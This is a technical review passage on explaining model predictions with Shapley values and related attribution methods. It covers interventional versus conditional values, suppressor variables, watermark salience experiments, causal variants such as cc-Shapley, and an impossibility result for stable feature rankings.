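$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 - t, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + t, \qquad \text{where } t = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

The interventional scores are $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$, and $t$ is the credit that correlation moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$. If $t$ is negative, credit moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$. For example, if the coefficients are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the interventional scores are 2 and 3. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores are 2.45 and 2.55, so the feature with the larger coefficient loses credit and the two scores are almost equal.

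Correlation can also raise the score of the feature that the model uses. For $f = x_1$ at the unusual input (2, −2), the formula gives $x_1$ a score of 2.9 and $x_2$ a score of −0.9, for a prediction of 2. Someone who knew only that $x_2 = -2$ would expect a prediction of −1.8. Learning $x_1$ would then raise that expectation by 3.8, which increases the score of $x_1$. Conditional scores describe how each piece of information changes the expected prediction, not what the model does with each number.

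### Should a feature the model ignores get credit?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but used interventional values as an approximation because they are easier to compute. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tried to improve this approximation. They warn that treating the features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Their results therefore don't show whether conditional values are the right target.

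Janzing and colleagues think it is the wrong one. In their view the approximation was right all along, and attempts to improve it make SHAP worse. Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.9, and the conditional method credits $x_2$ with the resulting change in the prediction. Setting the model's second input to 1 leaves the first input alone, and the prediction doesn't move. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone has set,

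$$E[f \mid x_2 = 1] = 0.9, \qquad E[f \mid do(x_2 = 1)] = 0.$$

An explanation of what the model computes, they argue, needs the second quantity.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. Shapley's theorem guarantees that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, but this guarantee applies to the value function and not to the model. Once the value function includes the correlations in the data, $x_2$ contributes to it and can get credit even though the model ignores it. In one of their examples, the model is $f(x, y) = y^2$, and in the data $x$ is always 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, except for a rare input (5, 5). At that input, the prediction is 25, while the average is about 2.5. The conditional method splits the difference equally between the two features, so $x$ gets 11.25 even though the model ignores it.

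"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" reports the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. The paper proposes Baseline Shapley, which replaces each unknown feature with its value in one chosen reference input and gives all seven unused features a score of zero.

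Defenders of conditional values reply that interventional scores depend on predictions nobody should care about. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that filling in one case's unknown features with values from another case makes sense only if the features are independent. They illustrate this by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and taking the rest from other images. A model may have to extrapolate to respond to such a composite, so an interventional score can be faithful to the model's formula but give little information about how the model handles real digits.

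Both sides appeal to fairness. Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model, and an auditor finds that it has a large conditional score. Sundararajan and Najmi would see a false alarm, because the score suggests that the model is sensitive to a feature it never receives. Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit, because the score can reveal that the model relies on a stand-in for ethnicity, such as postcode. Each side is right about one risk, since an auditor can't tell from a high conditional score whether the model uses the feature itself, or rule out a stand-in because the interventional score is zero. Chen and colleagues concede that an auditor could also find stand-ins just by checking which features are correlated with ethnicity.

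Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22. Interventional values depend on the model's behaviour outside the data, which a dishonest developer can exploit. They cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the synthetic inputs, so that SHAP made them look fair. The weakness of conditional values is that they depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation.

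Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a redundant feature. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent with mean 0, and the model returns their product. At the input (1, 1), the expected prediction is 0 when only one feature is known and 1 when both are, so each gets a score of 1/2. Now suppose the list of features also includes $C$, an exact copy of $B$. The expected prediction becomes 1 once $A$ and either copy are known. $A$ completes this pair in two thirds of the orders in which the features can be revealed, so its score rises to 2/3, while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The model's predictions have not changed, but $A$ now looks four times as important as $B$. The two copies have a combined score of 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 that $B$ had before $C$ was added.

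They conclude that neither version works as a general measure of importance, partly because Shapley values themselves are hard to interpret, even for independent features, when the model isn't a simple sum. Their examples show that a Shapley value can't serve every purpose, but don't rule out using one for a purpose that an analyst has stated in advance.

### Three tests of whether the purpose decides

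Chen and colleagues take that more permissive view, arguing that interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and that an analyst should choose between them according to the question. They ran tests on loans and genes, and another that shows most directly what conditional values do.

Chen and colleagues used health records from 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicted who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index (BMI). The interventional score for BMI was therefore zero for everyone. When they added BMI to the features being explained, the conditional method gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features, even though the model and its predictions hadn't changed. This is the redundant-feature problem in real data, except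 that BMI was only correlated with the other features and not a copy.

The loan test favoured interventional values, but its design made that almost inevitable. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, which is linear when its output is expressed as log-odds, a rescaled probability. The interventional score of a feature in a linear model is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average, as the test did, lowers the log-odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have made them fall faster. The result confirms that interventional values predict a model's response to changed inputs, which is what Janzing and colleagues claim for them, but it is not independent evidence for that claim.

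Conditional scores did better in the gene test partly because of the model. Chen and colleagues first used a Lasso, a linear model trained with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. From a group of correlated genes, a Lasso tends to keep a few and discard the rest. The discarded genes get interventional scores of zero, even if some of them are among the 40 that determine the simulated drug response. Conditional scores divide the credit among the whole group, including the discarded genes.

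Chen and colleagues then trained an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight. Interventional scores for this model recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores for the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants to find all the relevant genes may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

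The case for choosing between interventional and conditional values by purpose is stronger than the case for always using one of them. Janzing and colleagues are right that only interventional values isolate what the model does with each input. Conditional values are still acceptable if the reader knows that they measure information and that a feature the model doesn't use can have a high score. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the value function as a modelling choice that any study should report. But an analyst with good reason to use conditional values still has to estimate them.

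### Why conditional values are hard to estimate

The first difficulty is that a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets, and each needs its own conditional expectation. Ten features give 1,024 subsets and 14 give 16,384.

Second, data rarely contain enough similar cases. The obvious way to estimate the prediction given $x_2 = 1$ is to average the model's output over training rows with $x_2 = 1$. With precise measurements, the input itself may be the only such row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that whichever feature comes first then singles out the input and receives the entire difference from the average prediction, while later features receive nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same score, whatever the model. In the running example, both features would score 0.5.

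A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting rows as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the input. This helped, but the two settings gave different scores, and they found no clear way to decide how close a match should be.

Statisticians have developed two main alternatives. One is to model how the features depend on each other, for example by assuming a joint normal distribution or training a generative model, and then draw realistic values for the unknown features. The other is to use regression, training a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone. With squared error as the loss, the best possible prediction is the conditional expectation. Frye and colleagues developed a method of each kind. Regression usually works best with a separate model for each subset of known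 features, but training thousands of models can take days.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) reduce this computation with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so the same network can handle every subset. They tested it on real datasets, including two versions of one about abalone, a shellfish.

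The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated value for each subset. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimator would not reach zero, because the missing features usually affect the prediction. The scale differs between datasets, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

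| Dataset | Features | Assuming independence | Best TabPFN version | A strong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 (generative model) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 (linear regressions) |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 (random forests) |
| Adult (census incomes) | 14 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 (boosted trees) |

TabPFN gave the best results on both abalone datasets and on the diabetes data, though by small margins. Its main advantage was speed. On the full abalone data it took about 4 minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours for the generative model, although TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the generative model did not. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods on the Adult and Wine data. That is fair for the Adult data, but on the Wine data its error was about 80% higher than that of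 random forests and only 11% lower than that of assuming independence.

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the Wine and Adult models were built from trees, so their predictions change in steps, while TabPFN works best on smooth functions. An estimator should therefore resemble the model it is used to explain. The choice of value function can also matter a lot. In the abalone row, where the features have an average correlation of 0.89, assuming independence raised the error about eightfold.

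Simulations, where the true values are known, support the same conclusion. For eight normally distributed features and a smooth model, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, but methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were even more accurate because their assumption was correct. When Olsen and Christensen repeated the experiment with features from a different distribution, those methods became notably less accurate.

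### How certain are the estimates?

Most software reports a conditional Shapley value as a single number. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds a confidence interval for a global version of the score, which measures how much each feature helps recover the model's predictions.

The calculation needs the squared gap between a prediction and its conditional average, but the usual estimate of this is too large on average. It estimates the conditional average from a limited number of random draws, and squaring the gap also squares the random error. Gnasso divides the draws into two halves, computes a gap from each, and multiplies the two gaps. The errors in the two gaps are independent, so they cancel on average.

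In simulations with 500 rows and independent normal features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. Gnasso then made the first two features correlated and repeated the experiment 60 times at each level of correlation.

| Correlation | Intervals containing the true value, $x_1$ | Intervals containing the true value, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
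| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

With 60 repetitions, each percentage could be off by several points, but the decline at a correlation of 0.9 is much too large to be chance. Gnasso found that more data did not fix the decline. The estimates approach the right values, but the formula for their uncertainty gives intervals that are too narrow, so the intervals are least reliable for strongly correlated features, where the choice between conditional and interventional values matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the correlated features as one group, or estimating the uncertainty by bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data.

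The intervals are also reliable only if the estimator correctly models how the features are related. In another simulation, two features were most strongly related at low values, but the estimator assumed the kind of dependence found in normally distributed data. Coverage for those two features fell to 80% and 88%.

Gnasso also ran both versions of the score on the same data. The model was $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, and the unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.72 and 1.28 for the conditional version, and 4 and 0 for the interventional version. The conditional method found $x_2$ significant in all 60 repetitions, and the interventional method in 5% of them. Both results are correct because the two methods estimate different quantities, so a significant conditional score does not show that a model uses a feature. Such scores may be common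 in practice. When Gnasso analysed two real datasets, on concrete strength and Californian house prices, all eight features in each had significant conditional scores.

### What causal variants need

A third approach uses knowledge about which features influence which. Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal features only in orders that put causes before their effects. Rozenfeld and Kumar et al. both discuss this idea but draw different lessons from it.

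In the running example, the scores at the input (1, 1) depend heavily on which feature is assumed to influence the other. If $x_1$ influences $x_2$, only the order that starts with $x_1$ counts, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ influences $x_1$, then $x_2$ comes first and gets 0.9, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.1. Averaging the two cases gives 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$, which are the ordinary conditional scores.

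Rozenfeld derives this result for any two-feature model and treats it as the decisive objection to conditional values. Conditional values behave as though each feature caused the other, when often neither does. Waist circumference and body-mass index, for instance, both reflect body fat. If a hidden common cause like this explains the correlation, changing $x_2$ alone would not change $x_1$, and a causal calculation would again give scores of 1 and 0. The objection is sound if conditional scores are read as effects, but weaker if they are read as measures of information, since one can learn about a cause from its effect.

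Causal variants need at least a partial account of the direction of influence, and the data used to train the model may not contain it. All three causal stories in the running example can produce the same normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, so no amount of such data could tell them apart. The knowledge has to come from experiments, the timing of events or an expert. Asymmetric values can work with a partial ordering of the features, but a method called Shapley Flow needs a causal diagram because it assigns credit to the diagram's links.

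Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a serious limitation, because the scores can change greatly with the analyst's assumptions. Rozenfeld replies that the ordinary methods also make causal assumptions but leave them unstated. The reply is partly persuasive, but stating an assumption does not make it true. An analyst who is unsure of the causal order can compute the scores under each plausible one. In the running example, this would show that the credit due to $x_1$ could be anything from 10% to 100% of the prediction, depending on the causal order, which the model does not contain.

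## Why do features that say nothing about the outcome get credit?

In the running example, $x_2$ carried information about the outcome but the model ignored it. The opposite can also happen, when a model needs a feature that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose an instrument records a signal $s$ mixed with interference $n$, while a second probe records only the interference. The signal and the interference are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has to predict the signal:

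$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = s.$$

The feature $x_2$ is independent of $y$, so it can't predict $y$ on its own. But the best model, $f = x_1 - x_2$, uses it to remove the interference from $x_1$ and recover the signal exactly. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It helps because it is correlated with $x_1$ (with a coefficient of 0.71), so this is another effect of correlated features.

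When the signal is 1 and the interference is −1, the instrument reads 0, the probe reads −1, and the model correctly returns $0 - (-1) = 1$. The average prediction is 0, so the interventional Shapley values must add up to 1, and so must the conditional ones.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 0$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2 = -1$ only | 1 | 0 |
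| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional calculation gives $x_1$ its overall average of 0, and the model returns 1. The conditional calculation allows for the fact that the instrument averages −1 when the interference is −1, and the two cancel. When only $x_1$ is known, the expected signal is half the reading, which is 0. The interventional scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1,$$

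and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5.$$

The interventional method and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) both give all the credit to the probe, $x_2$, even though it is independent of the outcome. This makes some sense because the reading of 0 is average, and the model needs $x_2$ to recover the signal of 1 behind it. Conditional values reduce the credit given to $x_2$ here but do not remove it. In general, they give $x_2$ a score of $(s - n)/4$, which is zero only when the signal and the interference are equal.

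The three standards of correctness give different answers for the global scores too.

| Standard | What the number measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rise in error when the feature is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| World | Fall in error from predicting with this feature alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retraining | Rise in error when the best model is refitted without the feature | 1 | 0.5 |

The suppressor gets zero credit only under the world standard. Under the retraining standard, it gets credit for half the variance of the outcome, because a model trained on $x_1$ alone can explain only the other half.

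### From linear weights to attribution methods

Haufe and other brain-imaging researchers used this kind of example in 2014 to warn against interpreting a linear model's weights as importance scores. Here the weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important. A neuroscientist who saw these weights on two brain regions might conclude that both were related to a disease, when the model used one of them only to cancel noise in the other.

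To fix this, they replaced each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which they called the activation pattern. In the example, the output equals $s$. Its covariance is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so the suppressor $x_2$ gets no credit.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical case. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and make a better diagnosis. A clinician who sees that sex has a high attribution score may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

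"Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables" (Wilming et al., 2022) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. To test explanation methods against this rule, the study trained linear classifiers on artificial images from two classes. Each image combined a pattern that depended on the class, a distracting pattern that did not, and random noise. Most of the methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, failed to distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors, which are pixels that have no association with the class but help the classifier cancel out the distracting pattern.

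The failure does not come from small samples or poor training. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores mathematically for the best possible classifier. In their problem the outcome is −1 or 1, $x_1$ is the outcome plus noise, and $x_2$ is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best classifier satisfy

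$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can be larger in magnitude than the informative feature's weight. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −1.01 times the informative feature's. Permutation importance is then about 1.91 for the informative feature, $x_1$, and about 0.51 for the suppressor, $x_2$.

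The activation pattern again gave the suppressor zero, as did one version of the Shapley value. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that the Shapley result holds only for that problem and a particular approximation. In the instrument example, a Shapley value that divides the explained variance gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$.

### The model does use the suppressor

A defender of these methods can reply that the scores are right because the formula, $x_1 - x_2$, depends as much on $x_2$ as on $x_1$. If the probe breaks and reads 0 instead of −1, the prediction falls from 1 to 0, as the interventional score of 1 implies. An engineer who maintains the probe needs to know this, and a method that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would hide it. Wilming and Budding themselves distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the outcome, and in their two-feature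 example the suppressor influences the model but is unrelated to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such cases. The prediction equals the signal, so it is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the interference rises from −1 to 0, both readings rise by 1 and the prediction stays at 1. They argue that nobody can change $x_2$ alone in the real world, so a calculation that changes it alone reveals little about the model.

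The two sides have different changes in mind. Changing the number that the model receives alters the prediction, but changing the interference itself does not. The reply seems sound for questions about the first kind of change, which includes broken sensors and data-entry errors. It fails when someone treats the score as a fact about the outcome, as the clinician did with sex. A high score can also mislead an auditor, because a model that includes race may get one by discriminating by race or by subtracting the influence of race from another feature.

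The rule that an important feature must be associated with the outcome can exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the outcome is the product of two fair coin flips, each scored as 1 or −1. Neither flip helps predict the outcome by itself, but together they determine it. A test that examines one feature at a time would dismiss both. Martin and Haufe accept that such tests are insufficient for this reason, although the tests avoid crediting suppressors.

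A common way to check an attribution is to remove the features with high scores and see whether the model's accuracy falls. This test cannot settle the dispute, because it measures whether the attribution agrees with the model, and both sides already accept that it does. Deleting $x_2$ from the formula raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a method that credits the suppressor passes.

### Why does a watermark get a high score?

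In 2019, Lapuschkin and others applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the pixels, to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one of the classes. Many researchers took this as evidence that attribution methods can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut, but a watermark could also get a high score because it is a suppressor, is new to the model, or simply stands out.

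Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal, so it didn't help predict the animal, but a model might still learn to subtract it from the picture. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 image networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

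The networks learned to use the watermark when it was informative. Clark and Oliveira's team measured accuracy as the probability that a network correctly ranks a random cat picture relative to a random dog picture. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on data similar to their training data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both.

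The researchers then used five attribution methods to explain the predictions for each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average score of a pixel in the watermark by the average score of a pixel in the whole picture, ignoring plus and minus signs. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels get no more credit than average. These are the ratios for Integrated Gradients on cat pictures, with a simple edge-detecting filter for comparison.

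| Watermarks in the training data | Watermark visible in test picture | No watermark in test picture |
|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| On half of each | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| None | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge filter, which uses no model | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The visibility of the watermark matters most. Across the five methods, it explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. Novelty explained between 3% and 33% when the researchers compared networks that had never seen a watermark with either of the other groups. Informativeness is not the main cause, because the first row would then stand out. Neither is suppression, because the second row would then be well above the third, and it is lower.

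A further test reversed the colour scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark area less credit when the watermark was visible than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. This fits its formula, which gives little credit to pixels close to the baseline, here zero. Reversing the scale moves bright pixels from far above the baseline to near it.

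A second experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of the whole picture. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more credit in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

Clark and Oliveira's team conclude that these attributions depend largely on the test picture and very little on what the model learned. Their evidence supports the first claim well for the one type of network and the default settings they tested, but the second claim is less certain. The accuracy of networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their predictions and may deserve some of its credit. Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden a difference, since an informative watermark should push predictions towards "dog"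 and an uninformative one need not.

A highlighted watermark is not evidence that a network has learned a shortcut, and the right response depends on whether the watermark was informative in training. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did just as well on pictures without it, so a developer who tried to stop them from using it would gain nothing and might make them worse.

### Correcting the scores with local patterns

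The activation pattern works for linear models, but most models that need explaining are not linear. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Fit a simple linear model around the input, as LIME does.
2. Take real training rows and give more weight to those near the input.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output among those rows, divided by the variance of that output.

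They prove that this gives a suppressor a score of zero in a small non-linear problem. The proof assumes that features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset, which is reasonable only if the neighbourhood is wide. In the instrument example, weighting the rows by a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 would give $x_1$ a score of 2/3 and $x_2$ a score of −1/3. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores become proportional to the original weights of 1 and −1.

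The main test used XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the class depends on block shapes laid over noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors. PatternLocal gave the most accurate scores in most of the non-linear problems, although edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved around on smoothed noise. But Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on images whose correct answers they knew, which a user with real data could not do.

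The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The numbers below measure how far the credit would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance, so lower is better.

| Method | All image regions | Only regions scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

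Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic because people look mainly at the highlighted regions. That is fair, but it makes the ranking depend on the cut-off. Even above a cut-off of 0.9, about 83% of PatternLocal's credit fell outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied much more from scan to scan.

### Removing the correlation before training

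Suppressors occur only when features are correlated, so another approach, called whitening, is to transform the features until they are uncorrelated and train the model on the new ones. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Three of the transformations raised the average accuracy of the attribution scores almost to the level for uncorrelated noise, though the benefit varied between attribution methods. The other two transformations helped less.

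For the two-feature problem from the 2023 proofs, only the partial regression transformation reduced the suppressor's weight to zero, although it was one of the two weaker performers on images. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. In the instrument example, the new first feature is $x_1 - x_2$, which is already the finished model, so the second feature gets a weight of zero. The subtraction still happens, but the attribution does not count it because it is now part of preparing the data.

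Sphering, a whitening transformation that did well on images, changes the weights in the same example from 1 and −1 to about 0.89 and −0.45. It also mixes the features. The new second feature, $(2n - s)/\sqrt{5}$, contains some of the signal, so its score is no longer a score for the probe. Clark and Karastoyanov's team conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors, and warn that it could make explanations worse when the data contain more underlying signals than features.

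### Using causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe argue that correcting the scores takes causal knowledge, which the data alone may not supply. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both the disease and the carbohydrates in the meal raise the glucose reading, but one breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}.$$

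In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 20% for a patient with the average carbohydrate intake of 60. The probability is 99% for an intake of 20 and less than 0.1% for an intake of 100, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values based on these probabilities give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

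Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley treats the feature being scored as observed and all the other known features as set by someone. If someone set the glucose level to 130 by hand, that level would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so learning about breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets a score of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the same holds for any feature that is unrelated to the outcome in the causal diagram.

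They also simulated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and compared one feature's importance alone with its importance once a second feature was known. When both the first feature and the outcome influenced the second, directly or through other variables, observing the second often substantially changed the first's importance, but setting its value did not. In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body-mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley gave scores closer to each protein's individual association with the target, but nobody knows the correct scores for those data.

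The method requires a correct causal diagram with no hidden common causes. In the linear simulations, an algorithm could recover the diagram from the data, but only because the relationships were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. Like conditional Shapley values, the method also takes a lot of computation, because it trains two models for each combination of a feature and a set of known features. Martin and Haufe do not apply it to images, where the same pixel can show a different object in each picture.

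cc-Shapley also makes the scores harder to interpret. In the instrument example, if the interference that the probe records disturbs the instrument, cc-Shapley gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0 for a prediction of 1, so the scores no longer have the efficiency property. Because they describe how features relate to the outcome, not how a particular model works, the engineer would not learn from them that the prediction fails when the probe does.

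## Why does the ranking of correlated features change when a model is retrained?

When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either and predict equally well. Retraining may produce a model that relies on the other feature, which reverses their ranking even though the scores are correct for each model.

Suppose the outcome in the running example is now $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the correlation is still 0.9. Training on two different samples might produce the models

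$$f_A = 1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2.$$

At the input (1, 1), both models predict 2. The interventional Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.1 and 0.9 in the first model and 0.9 and 1.1 in the second, so the two features swap ranks.

The data hardly distinguish between these models. If a model gives weight $1 + a$ to one feature and $1 - a$ to the other, its extra mean squared error is

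$$a^2\,\text{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2a^2(1-\rho).$$

For $a = 0.1$ this is 0.002, a tenth of what it would be without correlation, and it shrinks to 0 as the correlation approaches 1. With 500 training rows and a noise variance of 1, the gap between the two least-squares coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the 0.2 gap in both models above is ordinary. More data would narrow the gap, but because the true coefficients are equal, each feature would still rank first half the time.

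### A short impossibility proof

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about three properties that people might want from a ranking of features:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution score for $j$ is higher. This is agreement with the scores, so it takes for granted that the scores themselves are right.
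- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the possible trained models one looks at.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with efficiency, which some papers also call completeness.)

The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if, for some pair of features $j$ and $k$, one possible model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must then keep that order for the second model, but the second model scores $k$ higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it. If the ranking instead places $k$ above $j$, it is not faithful to the first model.

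Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proof's only assumption is that two such models exist. Correlation isn't part of the proof, but it matters because it makes such pairs common.

If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in any model that scores them differently produces a model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, it will produce each ranking equally often, so any fixed ranking will be wrong for about half of the models.

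### How uneven are the scores in boosted trees?

The theorem does not show how far apart the scores of two interchangeable features will be in any one model. Caraker and colleagues estimate this for gradient boosting, which trains trees one after another, each on the errors that the earlier trees left. Once a tree has split on $x_1$, much of what $x_2$ could have explained is gone as well. They assume that $x_2$ keeps only the share $1 - \rho^2$ of its signal, and that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the model splits on it. The first feature's score is then larger by a factor of

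$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

or about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. Lean confirms that the formula follows from these assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them.

In practice the factor is much smaller, because one split only divides the rows into two groups and can't capture all of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best single split captures $2/\pi$ of the variance, or 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore replaced $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$ and estimated $\alpha$ from simulations, getting 0.60 for trees with a single split. The table compares both formulas with the measured ratio of split counts.

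| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Corrected formula, $\alpha = 0.60$ | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
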